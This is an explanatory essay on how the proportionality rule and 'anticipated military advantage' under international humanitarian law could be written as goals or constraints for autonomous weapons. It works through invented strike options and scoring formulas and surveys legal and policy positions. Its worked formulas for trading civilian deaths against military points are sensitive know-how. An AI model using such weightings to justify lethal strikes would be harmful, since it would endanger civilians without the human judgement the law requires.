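# Writing "anticipated military advantage" and proportionality as explicit goals for an autonomous system

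## The proportionality rule and what it means to give a machine a goal

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It bans attacks aimed at civilians, but not every attack that kills them, because soldiers, depots and command posts are often located among homes and workplaces. Lawyers use the term "incidental harm" for civilian deaths, injuries and damage caused by an attack aimed at a military target. The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.

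Commanders apply the proportionality rule by judgement, often with a lawyer at hand. Autonomous weapon systems raise the question of whether anyone could write the rule down for a machine. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, define these systems as weapons that, once activated, identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. People program the target profiles beforehand, but conditions at the scene partly trigger the use of force, so those who launch the weapon will not necessarily know exactly what it will strike, or where or when. They must either weigh harm against advantage early, using assumptions about conditions at the time of attack, or leave some of the weighing to the machine. Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether international humanitarian law (IHL) lets a state entrust this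 kind of value judgement to a machine, and states have discussed the matter in United Nations talks for more than a decade.

### Three separate duties

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the treaty text of the proportionality rule. Article 51(5)(b) forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian death, civilian injury, damage to civilian objects or some combination of these, if the harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) repeats this wording and requires the people who plan or decide on attacks to "refrain from deciding to launch" such an attack. The duty continues after the decision. Under Article 57(2)(b), a pilot who arrives over the target and finds more civilians than the planners expected must reassess the attack and cancel or suspend it if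 the harm would now be excessive.

The rule also applies to states that have not joined the Protocol. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) found that state practice has made it customary law in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but its Law of War Manual contains the rule.

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) imposes a separate duty on attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods "with a view to avoiding, and in any event to minimizing" incidental harm. Suppose a strike on a depot at noon would probably kill two people in the workshop next door, and two deaths would not be excessive. If the workshop is empty at midnight and the depot will still be there, an attacker who strikes at noon anyway has obeyed the proportionality rule but broken this one. The *Tallinn Manual*, in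 which an international group of experts set out how the law applies to cyber warfare, likewise states that the attacker must take steps to minimise civilian harm whether or not that harm would be excessive. As Queguiner argues, these precautions are binding obligations, not just recommended practice.

Article 57(3) requires an attacker choosing between military objectives that would yield "a similar military advantage" to select the one whose attack is expected to cause the "least danger to civilian lives and to civilian objects". If an army could cut a supply line equally well by attacking a bridge in a town or one in open country, it must choose the one in open country.

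The proportionality rule compares a single attack with a limit, the duty to minimise compares ways of attacking the same target, and the duty in Article 57(3) compares targets. Laurent Gisel writes in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the record of a 2016 meeting of about twenty experts in Quebec, that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and also did not expect the harm to be excessive. A machine that checked only for excessive harm would treat every attack under the limit as equally acceptable, so it would break the law whenever it chose one despite having a feasible, less harmful way to attack.

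### "Excessive" and "clearly excessive"

The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, also covers disproportionate attacks, but it is a poor text to encode. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes it a war crime, in international armed conflicts, to intentionally launch an attack while knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the concrete and direct "overall" military advantage the attacker anticipates. The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2) of Additional Protocol I contains neither "clearly" nor "overall".

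The word "clearly" makes a conviction harder to obtain, while "overall" allows more of what the attacker stood to gain to count. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which sets out what a prosecutor must prove for each crime, says in a footnote that the advantage must have been foreseeable to the perpetrator at the time, but may be far from the target in time or place. (How far the ordinary rule allows this is one of several disputes over what counts as advantage.) Another footnote says that the knowledge requirement is met only if the accused personally made the value judgement that the harm would be clearly excessive, and that the court must assess that judgement on the information the accused had.

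The experts in Quebec agreed that the standard under IHL is "excessive", not "clearly excessive", and that narrow readings by criminal courts should not affect it. A designer who copied the Rome Statute would therefore build a machine that avoids the war crime but still carries out unlawful attacks whose harm is excessive but not clearly so. The Statute's knowledge requirement carries over even less well, since the Court tries people and a program has no guilty mind to prove. IHL primarily binds the state or armed group, and as Gisel records, a party to a conflict can violate the rule even where no individual is criminally responsible. For these reasons, the Protocol is the better text for a designer to work from.

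### A judgement made before the attack

Under the Protocol, the harm an attacker expects and the advantage they anticipate are both predictions. A later review must therefore assess what the attacker could have foreseen, and must not infer this from the actual result.

A 1999 air strike shows the difference between judging an attack by its outcome and judging it by what the attackers could have expected. On 12 April, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, which NATO believed to be part of a supply route for Serb forces. A passenger train was crossing. The person guiding the first bomb saw movement on the bridge too late to divert the weapon, and it hit the train. The bridge was still intact, so the same person aimed a second bomb at its far end, and that one also hit parts of the train. At least ten people died. The legal assessment of the first bomb depends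 on what the crew could have expected when they released it, before anyone on board had seen a train, and not on weighing the deaths against a bridge that survived that bomb. The crew knew more when they released the second bomb, so its assessment has to take that information into account.

The account comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY, whose prosecutor had a committee review the whole NATO campaign. The committee reported in 2000 that it had found no incident requiring a criminal investigation. Its more lasting contribution was a standard for applying the proportionality rule. The committee wrote that the rule requires comparing "unlike quantities and values", and that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably not assign the same relative values to them. Commanders from different armies might also disagree in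 close cases. The committee proposed using the values of the "reasonable military commander", and expected such commanders to agree in many cases that harm was clearly disproportionate. It gave as easy examples that nobody may bomb a refugee camp because the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers, and that a farmer ploughing nearby does not protect an ammunition dump from attack.

Three years later, the same tribunal's judges put the test in more general terms. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of a general who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, they asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected when making reasonable use of the information available. Because of that last condition, the designer of a machine could not reduce this duty by leaving out a sensor or data link that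 a careful attacker would have used, and then plead that the system had no sign of civilians.

Lawyers disagree about how objective this standard is. Some of the experts in Quebec held that even an honest and rational commander's assessment is ultimately subjective. Others answered that the law must aim for decisions based on objective criteria, since it cannot sensibly order anyone to decide subjectively. One wanted to drop the word "commander" because it came from criminal law. The most awkward point for anyone hoping to program the standard was that, according to research, people with military expertise can react in radically different ways to similar scenarios. Henderson and Reece, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, note that the relevant treaties leave the key terms undefined and that judges have done little to explain them. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational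 Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), which describes how American commanders weigh an attack, quotes a legal scholar's remark that the weighing "is not an exact science".

The reasonable commander standard is thus a test for an answer that somebody has already reached, and in a close case several answers would pass it. It doesn't provide a procedure for reaching one, which a machine needs. The ICTY committee listed the questions that remain after one decides to apply the rule: what relative values to give to advantage and harm, what to include in the totals, over what time and area to measure them, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians. The committee thought that people might have to settle these questions case by case, but a programmer has to settle them, or decide how the machine will, before the first case arises.

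### Policy, goal function, constraint and weight

Any machine that acts by itself follows a policy, a rule that determines its action in each situation. People may write the policy line by line, or a training process may produce it. For a self-driving car, "take the motorway except in fog" is a policy, and so is a neural network with millions of internal numbers that turns camera images into steering movements.

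One common way to arrive at a policy is to start from a goal function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a number. The machine, or the process that trains it, then looks for the actions that score best. Suppose the designers of the car care about travel time and about safety. The motorway takes 20 minutes and carries a risk of serious accident of 3 in a million. A back road takes 26 minutes, with a risk of 1 in a million. The designers might write:

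cost = minutes + w × risk (in millionths)

The car takes the route with the lower cost. The weight w is the number of extra minutes the car will spend to avoid one more millionth of risk. If w is 2, the motorway costs 26 and the back road 28, so the car takes the motorway. If w is 4, the costs are 32 and 30, so it takes the back road, although the roads themselves haven't changed. The two routes tie when w is 3, so setting w slightly above or below 3 decides which route every passenger on this journey takes.

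A constraint, by contrast, is a condition that an action must meet whatever its score. If the designers forbid any route with a risk above 2 in a million, the system cannot take the motorway, even if it saved an hour. A constraint does not rank the routes that satisfy it, so designers often combine constraints with a goal function, which is used to choose among the permitted routes.

People make such choices all the time without a formula. A driver who takes the back road because the motorway "looks bad today" could not say how many minutes saved would justify a given risk of an accident, and nobody asks them to. A commander can study the images of a street, decide that too many people would die, and call off the strike. IHL requires the decision to be reasonable given the information available, but it does not require a figure. The commander's decisions over a year would no doubt imply some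 rough trade-off between lives and advantage, but nobody has to state it in advance, and it can change with details that nobody thought to list.

A computing system chooses between two options by comparing values, and something in the system has to determine which value wins. If the designers of the car drop the safety term from the formula, they have still chosen a weight. They have set w to zero, and the car will always take the faster road. A flat prohibition such as "never fire if a civilian is in view" also needs a number, because the software only estimates the probability that a shape is a civilian, and somebody must set the probability at which the prohibition applies. Even a language model that gives its reasons in ordinary language compares values. It computes a score for each word it might produce next, and an answer such as "excessive" comes from comparing those scores.

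Engineers could train the car to imitate the recorded choices of human drivers instead of writing a goal function for it, but the car would still trade time against risk. If, in tests, it takes the motorway when that saves 6 minutes and adds 2 millionths of risk, but takes the back road when the saving is only 5 minutes, its weight is between 2.5 and 3 minutes per millionth. No engineer picked that figure, and no line of code contains it. The car may also be inconsistent, with one rate in rain and another after dark, in which case no single weight describes it. A weapon trained on past strike decisions would be in the same position. It would carry over whatever rate of civilian deaths to military gain those decisions, including the unlawful ones, implied.

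### Four options

We can compare the different ways of writing the rule down using an invented case in which an autonomous aircraft can take one of the following four options.

| Option | Action | Anticipated advantage (points) | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strike the objective with a larger munition | 100 | 4 |
| B | Strike the same objective with a smaller munition | 80 | 1 |
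| C | Strike a lesser objective | 20 | 0.1 |
| D | Hold fire | 0 | 0 |

No law, court or army has set any of these numbers. The points have no natural unit and show only that somebody values the result of A five times as highly as the result of C. The death figures are averages over possible outcomes, so 0.1 can mean one chance in ten of killing one person or one chance in a hundred of killing ten. The table leaves out injuries and damage to civilian objects, which the treaty also covers.

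The proportionality rule applies to each strike separately. For A, it requires judging whether four deaths are excessive for 100 points of advantage. This can't be determined from the table, which doesn't include a limit on how many deaths a point of advantage can justify. If A, B and C are all excessive, the aircraft must hold fire.

The duty to minimise harm requires comparing A with B, the smaller munition, which spares three lives but gives up 20 points. Whether the law requires B depends on whether it is feasible. States commonly read "feasible" as "practicable in the circumstances, military considerations included", so the lost 20 points matter, though the treaty does not say how much. If B is feasible in that sense, A is unlawful even if four deaths would not have been excessive.

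Option C attacks a different objective, so Article 57(3) becomes relevant. But the duty it imposes applies only when the advantages are similar, and 20 points is far below 80. If C were worth 75 points, the attacker would probably have to choose it over B, because C has 0.1 expected deaths and B has 1. The two advantages become similar somewhere between 20 and 75 points, and whoever programs the aircraft has to specify where.

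## Deciding which judgements to hand to the machine

Before anyone specifies a target's value or how many deaths would be excessive, someone has to decide which judgements the aircraft's software will make in flight and which a person will make beforehand. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) splits the proportionality rule into three tasks: estimating the incidental harm, assessing the anticipated military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive relative to the advantage. Different people can do these tasks at different times. A general who could not calculate a blast radius can still judge whether an attack is worth the deaths that an analyst predicts, and armies already divide the work in this way. Zając writes about ethics, not law, but he starts from the legal wording and argues that his proposals would also satisfy a stricter moral standard.

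### What speaks for and against delegating each part

Estimating harm is the easiest part of a proportionality assessment to delegate. Armed forces already use software to predict what a weapon will do to the buildings and people around a target, and Zając regards this as a problem of physics. He notes that even sceptics about autonomous weapons don't dispute that a machine could make a basic estimate.

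A strike can cause deaths outside the blast. If an attack on a bridge also cuts off a city's electricity for several days, some people will die because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance. Zając thinks an attacker must count these deaths, and suggests that staff load the locations of power stations, waterworks and hospitals into the machine's memory, with restrictions on striking near them. That may work for buildings, but people are harder to count because they move. Software that performs well on familiar data may fail on a street unlike any in its training data. An enemy can also try to fool it. In 2017, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle. Some of the counting also requires legal judgement, because civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting don't count towards incidental harm, and it isn't always obvious who they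 are.

Military advantage is less suited to calculation. Destroying one tank may matter little unless it blocks the road that a commander has chosen for a major offensive, and no sensor on the aircraft can detect which road that is. Junior soldiers don't know the whole plan either, though. Zając points out that a tank crew usually fires on an enemy tank because it is dangerous, or because wearing down the enemy helps to win wars, and trusts its superiors to have judged the rest. A machine could use equally crude values for targets if someone supplied them.

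Zając would not delegate the judgement of whether harm is excessive. He asks how many lives it would be worth sacrificing to save Notre Dame from destruction. One person might say one and another ten, and a thousand seems clearly too many, but he would treat an exact answer as a sign of insanity. He argues that software without a human-level understanding of social and moral life cannot reason as such judgements require. Language models have become far better at discussing moral and legal cases since he wrote, so a claim about what software cannot do is now a weak reason for leaving the judgement to people. A better reason is that close cases have no agreed answer to check the machine's answer against.

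People are biased judges of whether civilian harm is excessive, though. Commanders tend to overrate the benefit of moves they favour and value their own soldiers' lives above those of enemy civilians. A machine has no comrades to protect and no career to advance, but its training data may come from people who have both.

### Judging in advance

Zając asks when people can judge proportionality for the machine ahead of time, rather than whether the machine can judge it.

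The simplest case is a place with no civilians. The proportionality question arises only if civilians or their property are close enough to be at risk and precautions cannot remove that risk. Zając expects that most naval targets and almost all aerial ones would not raise it, nor would some land targets in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Better precautions would add more targets to this group. Because an army can accept losing a machine, it can program one to hold fire until the enemy has fired, which would be a lot to ask of a soldier. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso objected that a weapon restricted in this way would be a "pointlessly expensive piece of weaponry". Zając replies that military planners now most want superiority at sea and, above all, in the air, and that a fighter jet could fly autonomously where there are no civilians and carry a pilot on harder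 missions.

In the four-option example, this restriction leaves only D, holding fire. Even C, the attack on the lesser objective, has 0.1 expected deaths, while Zając is willing to ignore only harm on the scale of a felled tree or a pothole in a country road. The restriction also depends on the area being empty. Airliners and fishing boats cross war zones, and refugees may walk into a valley the day after an officer has declared it clear. The machine therefore still needs a way to detect people, and a threshold for how probable their presence must be before it holds fire.

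Where civilians are present, a commander can make the difficult judgements about a particular target before launch. Suppose the commander studies the objective that A and B both attack and decides that more than two expected deaths would be excessive. The software then only has to estimate the harm and compare it with this limit. It rules out A, with 4 expected deaths, and allows B, with 1. Zając sees no moral difference between this and sending a pilot with the same instructions. The machine might even follow them more closely, because a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the estimate to stay within the limit.

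Such a judgement goes out of date. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as it does today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. Zając would therefore limit how long each authorisation lasts. If the situation changes and nobody can reach the machine, he considers this no worse than an out-of-contact submarine crew acting on old orders.

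The comparison overlooks that a pilot with old orders may see that the enemy has left the building and call off the attack. Software that updates only its estimate of harm would still carry out an attack expected to kill one person, even if the objective's value had fallen from 80 points to 5, unless its designers had given it a way to detect the change.

Zając's most disputed proposal concerns targets that nobody has picked out individually. In a war of attrition, an army might send autonomous weapons to find and destroy any tanks, artillery or air-defence vehicles in a given sector. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths destroying a typical tank there could justify, and the software would apply this limit to each tank it found. It would ignore any extra value a particular tank had, such as its position on a vital road. Zając therefore expects the machine to undervalue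 its targets and sometimes hold fire where a soldier would shoot. He admits that it may overvalue others. Destroying an abandoned tank, for example, achieves very little, but the machine may not be able to detect that the tank is abandoned. He replies that soldiers make this mistake too, and that commanders should allow for the machine's errors when deciding how to use it.

Other lawyers had already rejected assigning set values to targets. Marcus Wagner wrote that it is impossible to determine *a priori* what destroying a radar installation at a particular moment is worth. Zając agrees if "a priori" means outside the context of a particular war, but thinks commanders can often judge this some hours ahead. If they couldn't, he argues, they shouldn't use torpedoes or artillery, which also take time to arrive. Louise Doswald-Beck objected that nobody can say a factory is worth x civilians.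 Zając accepts this for a precise figure such as 241, but thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one civilian usually is not.

Amoroso objected that assigning a numerical value turns the judgement into arithmetic and leaves out indirect harm and the extra weight he would give some civilians, such as children. Zając refuses to rank civilians because he fears that people would start to see lower-ranked civilians as legitimate targets. He thinks staff can allow for indirect harm in advance. He also denies that following a formula drawn up beforehand is inhuman, since doctors do so in emergency triage and health services did so when they distributed COVID vaccines.

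The reply to Doswald-Beck leaves a designer to choose any number between 1 and 100 as the limit on civilian harm from attacking a tank. The software then applies that limit to every tank in the sector. A soldier's misjudgement affects one strike, but a limit that is too high affects every strike until somebody corrects it. Even when the expected harm is below the limit, the duty to minimise it still applies.

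### The case for keeping the judgement with people

On 24 November, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told a UN Security Council debate on technological change that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC reasons that international humanitarian law binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they cannot transfer this duty to a machine.

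Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest, for example to limited areas and periods, and to situations without civilians. Zając's proposal to use autonomous weapons only in areas without civilians fits this position fairly well. His "price tag" approach doesn't, because the ICRC wants people to be able to exercise judgement over a specific attack, and a commander who sets in advance the acceptable collateral damage for destroying each tank in a sector does not know which attacks will follow.

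Keeping a person in charge may not be enough if software has shaped what that person thinks. Armies also use decision-support systems, which inform the people who fire weapons. Such a system could in principle recommend a verdict, such as that a proposed strike is probably proportionate. A learned model would reach this verdict by matching the strike to patterns in past data, but the law requires a judgement on the case at hand, including features that no earlier case had. Moreover, the reasonable commander's sense of what is reasonable comes from training and experience in an army at war. The verdict also puts a value on human life, which critics of these systems think only a mortal being can appreciate. On this argument, a commander who simply adopts the recommendation has not made the judgement the law requires, even if the recommendation is correct.

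The argument is strongest against models that learn from past verdicts. It is weaker against a limit that a commander has set for one target, because the commander has judged that particular case in advance.

Decision-support systems that supply only information cause a different problem, which affects even the harm estimates that Zając is willing to delegate. If the screen shows "1 expected death" and nobody can explain how the software arrived at the figure, the commander has to weigh it without knowing what it leaves out. Human analysts also leave things out, but a commander can ask them about it. This is more a reason to be careful about how the software presents its estimates than a reason to go back to making them by hand.

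In *LAWS and the Law*, a 2022 paper on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Kevin Schieman asks what a machine would need in order to follow legal rules at all. A computer command gives an exact condition and action, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape to the right." A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Legal rules can lie anywhere between these extremes, and they may forbid, permit or require an action. Soldiers mostly grasp such differences without thinking, but a programmer has to represent them explicitly. Rules also affect one another, so even if B is not excessive, the aircraft must still compare it with C.

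Vague words are a further obstacle. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. The rule could restrict an attacker severely or hardly at all, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman cites research suggesting that people's everyday use of the word depends on social norms, so its meaning may vary from one community to another.

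He does not claim that these problems are insoluble. Today's language models can interpret vague legal wording much better than the software of 2022 could, which removes part of the difficulty. But even if a model can explain several readings of "reasonable", someone with the authority to do so still has to choose which one an army should apply, and people disagree about that too.

### Comparing machines with soldiers

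Human soldiers often break the law, so a machine might do better and still be far from perfect. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) argue that both optimists and pessimists about autonomous weapons treat the comparison between machines and soldiers as the central question, yet nobody has made it systematically. Writers have focused on the limits of the technology and offered little more than anecdotes about the cognitive errors that lead soldiers to violate IHL. Trabucco and Heller use two scenarios to sketch the missing research, and conclude that machines will eventually outperform soldiers in at least some combat situations.

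Both scenarios concern distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians, and the method is harder to extend to proportionality. A researcher can usually establish afterwards whether the person in the scenario was a civilian, and count how often soldiers and machines got it wrong. Researchers can also score estimates of harm this way, at least over many strikes. They can't do the same for judgements about whether harm is excessive, because experienced officers disagree about the close cases. A test could still show whether soldiers or machines more often approve attacks that nearly everyone considers excessive, or give different answers to the same case on different days. Some lawyers would reject even that test, because they believe the law requires people to exercise judgement and not just to produce acceptable results.

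Advance control directives are meant to keep human judgement in the use of machines in fights too fast for people to follow. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher who proposed them in 2023, took the idea from medicine. In an advance care directive, a patient tells doctors which treatments to give or withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide. Similarly, a commander would take time before an operation to set out what the machine may do and under what conditions, and would accept responsibility for what followed. Devitt also intended the directives for very slow operations, in which nobody could stay alert long enough to supervise the machine.

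Zając's preset limits would fit easily into such a directive, which could add conditions on time, place and type of target. The medical comparison is imperfect, though, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts strangers at risk. Doctors can also ask a patient's family what an unclear sentence meant, but a machine in the middle of a battle has only the encoded conditions. The commander would have to decide in advance what the machine should do in situations the directive doesn't cover. Holding fire is the obvious choice, although it can also lead to deaths if the machine is defending people.

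### Where states stand

A treaty could settle which judgements people must keep, but states have not agreed to negotiate one. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that international humanitarian law already governs the technology.

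Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the draft mandate's wording was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., after Russia objected, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who wants a treaty, calls this a setback, while the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward".

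For now, designers have to work with the existing law. In 2023, seven states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, submitted draft articles to the same talks on how they would apply it. To respect proportionality, users would have to consider whether civilians will be in the area while the weapon operates, and how well the weapon performs in targeting. People can consider both before launch, so this approach is compatible with preset limits.

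American policy is similarly open. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't specify who must judge whether harm is excessive, or when. An operator who approves every strike could meet the requirement for "appropriate" judgement, and so might a commander who sets a limit the evening before.

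The arrangements leave different parts of the judgement to people:

| Arrangement | Estimating harm | Assessing advantage | Judging excessiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software informs, commander decides | Software, with staff | People, for each attack | People, for each attack |
| Use only in areas without civilians | People, when they declare the area clear | People, when they choose the mission | Nobody, as the machine holds fire if civilians appear |
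| Preset limit for one target | Software | People, hours before | People, hours before |
| Price tag for a class of targets | Software | People, every few days | People, every few days |
| Advance control directive | Software | People, before the operation | People, before the operation |
| Full delegation | Software | Software | Software, using a rule that people wrote or trained |

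## Giving military advantage a number

A commander who decides that more than two expected deaths would be excessive for a target has judged the military advantage of attacking it without giving that advantage a number. Software that has to compare targets, or assess them by itself, needs the number. The four-option example assigned 100, 80 and 20 points without explaining how they were chosen. The treaty's phrase, "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", limits what such values may include, though lawyers disagree about how much.

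### What each word lets in

Only the military effects of an attack can add to its score, but definitions of "military" differ. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I recognised only ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened. A later Harvard manual on air and missile warfare accepts any consequence that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's, so cutting a headquarters' communications would count even if the attacker gained no ground. Purely political, economic or social gains count under neither definition. Gisel records that experts who met in Quebec also generally did not count the hope that power cuts would turn a city's population against the war. Some would count an effect on enemy soldiers' minds, for example when a commander has good reason to think that a strike will make a unit surrender.

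The line between military and political gains isn't fully settled. *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, a 2018 paper by the lawyer Elliot Winter, cites a claims commission that found an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station proportionate, partly because Ethiopia meant it to push Eritrea towards a ceasefire. If a designer leaves political pressure out of the formula for military advantage, the same attack can justify less civilian harm.

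"Concrete" excludes advantages that are only hoped for or guessed at. The Quebec experts understood it to mean real, definable and quantifiable, and the British military manual has the similar phrase "identifiable and quantifiable", but neither specifies a unit of measurement. The word doesn't require a large advantage, since a small one can justify an attack if the only expected harm is slight damage to property.

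Most of the experts also connected "concrete" with likelihood. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander will be in a building when the bomb arrives. That chance adds to the advantage, but less than the commander's confirmed presence would. "Anticipated" points the same way, because an attacker can only predict. A formula can handle this by listing the possible results of a strike and multiplying the worth of each by its probability:

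anticipated advantage = (probability of result 1 × its worth) + (probability of result 2 × its worth) + …

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a targeting system that applies the legal tests and computes advantage in this way. The points in the four-option example could be averages of this kind. If destroying the objective is worth 125 points and the larger munition has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, A scores 100. If the smaller munition has a 64 per cent chance, B scores 80.

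Multiplying value by probability can give too much weight to very unlikely gains. A one-in-10,000 chance of a result worth a million points also averages 100, yet one suggestion in Quebec was that a huge gain that is incredibly unlikely is not a relevant advantage. The formula therefore needs a minimum probability. Zurek and colleagues include one, so that the system considers only results with a reasonable chance of occurring. The calculation then depends on how the programmer divides up the results. With a minimum of 5 per cent, an 8 per cent chance of killing "a senior commander" counts, but if the programmer lists two commanders separately, at 4 per cent each, the system ignores both. The minimum would also remove unlikely civilian harm from the calculation.

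The word "direct" refers to the causal chain between the attack and the gain. In one of the Quebec scenarios, an enemy command post was in a crowded city centre, where attacking it would cause excessive harm. A power station on the outskirts supplied the post as well as homes and hospitals. Bombing the station would cut the power, which might silence the post, which might in turn weaken the city's defence. One expert proposed counting only gains that follow in a single causal step, though that step could start from the operation as a whole rather than from each bomb. Another thought armed forces might accept a larger number of steps. Several rejected counting steps at all as a misunderstanding of how commanders think, and required only that the attack itself, not some outside cause, bring about the gain.

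A fixed number of steps would be much the easiest of these to encode, but the number of steps in a chain depends on how finely somebody has described it. The experts disagreed in a similar way about generators at the command post. One thought that they would reduce the advantage of bombing the power station. Another thought that they would remove it, because the post would keep working and the attacker would have to stop it some other way.

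### Disputes that would change the formula

Ten states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, declared when they joined the Protocol that they would measure advantage over the attack as a whole, not over isolated parts of it. The standard example is the Allied bombing of bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais in 1944, which was meant to make the Germans expect a landing there instead of in Normandy. Each raid achieved little locally, but the deception gave the Allies a large advantage. The judges in the *Galić* case, by contrast, assessed the shelling of a crowd at a football match as a single incident.

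The American position is wider still. The US Law of War Manual, as the Lieber Institute's article explains, lets a commander assess advantage in the full context of the war strategy. The experts in Quebec wanted a limit, and described the "attack as a whole" as a finite operation. Some warned against crediting a strike with the value of winning the war, which would seem to outweigh any number of deaths. They suggested taking the advantage that the specific attack offers, seen in the light of the larger one. One way to write that down is:

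advantage of a strike = worth of the operation with the strike − worth of the operation without it

Suppose option C is a feint. On its own it gains 20 points, but the whole operation is worth 300 points with it and 230 without it, so its advantage measured across the operation is 70 points. Someone still has to decide where the operation ends. Winter accepts this wider measure of advantage only if the attacker measures harm just as widely, including long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. Widening only the measure of advantage would make every attack look better than it is.

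It is harder to decide whether the safety of the attacker's own soldiers counts as military advantage. The Quebec experts generally agreed that it does when the soldiers are under fire, so that destroying a tank that is about to shoot at them is worth more than destroying the same tank when it isn't. If B would save two soldiers under fire, and the formula gives 10 points for each, B's score rises from 80 to 100.

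Many of the experts would not add those points in a planned attack, because the attacker could protect the soldiers by not sending them. They also saw that an army could abuse the rule by sending more soldiers into danger to justify more civilian deaths. A few would count the soldiers' safety in every attack, and one would never count it. Even one of those few set a limit. Suppose a target justifies at most five civilian deaths, and bombing from low altitude would kill five but endanger the pilot. In this expert's view, the attacker can't fly higher, kill seven and add the pilot's safety to the advantage. This last case mostly disappears with an unmanned aircraft, but the software would still need data on whether soldiers on the ground are under fire.

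Several experts would also count protecting civilians from enemy attack as a military advantage. Otherwise, they argued, a strike on a low-ranking fighter who is about to commit a massacre might become unlawful as soon as it endangered any bystander. A few experts doubted that this gain was "military". A designer who includes it will have civilian lives on both sides of the comparison, and must make sure the software doesn't count the same lives twice, once as an advantage and once as a reduction in harm.

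Experts disagreed about how far ahead gains may count. One held that gains must appear in the short run, while others would include the slow erosion of the enemy's strength if the attack directly causes it. A designer might compromise by reducing future gains by, say, 10 per cent for every week of delay. An attack might destroy a missile today that the enemy is saving for the last month of the war, and several experts regarded that advantage as direct. On their view, a discount based only on delay would undervalue the missile, and the discount should depend instead on how many other things have to happen before the gain arrives.

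An attack can also have military disadvantages for the attacker. In another scenario, an enemy commander was riding in a taxi with the driver and four civilian passengers. Killing him would disrupt enemy operations in the area's main town, but it would also make civilians less willing to pass on information and drive some relatives of the dead to join the enemy. The experts had no doubt that these disadvantages mattered operationally but hesitated to say they mattered legally. If the commander's death is worth 90 points and the disadvantages are worth 30, the legal advantage could be 90 or 60, depending on whether the disadvantages are subtracted. Using 60 would be more cautious, because a lower advantage justifies fewer deaths.

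### Where the number could come from

Zurek and colleagues treat military advantage as a general value made up of narrower ones, such as ground gained and enemy activity disrupted. They take the list of narrower values and a mechanism for combining their scores from earlier work on the same project, which *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) describes as a formal model with an experimental verification. For each narrower value, the system needs a value function that turns a predicted result into a number.

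The first source of such a function is a formula that somebody writes, using facts such as the type of weapon and the number of soldiers present. Here is an invented one:

points = 5 × square kilometres gained + 2 × hours of enemy activity disrupted

Suppose an officer assigns 5 points to each square kilometre gained and 2 to each hour of enemy disruption. Option A gains 10 square kilometres and disrupts the enemy for 25 hours, so it scores 100. Option B uses a smaller munition that leaves the road intact, so troops can advance over 12 square kilometres, but the enemy recovers after 10 hours, and it scores 80. Option C gains no ground and disrupts the enemy for 10 hours, so it scores 20. If a second officer expects the same effects but assigns 2.5 points to a square kilometre and 3 to an hour, A still scores 100, but B falls to 60 and C rises to 30.

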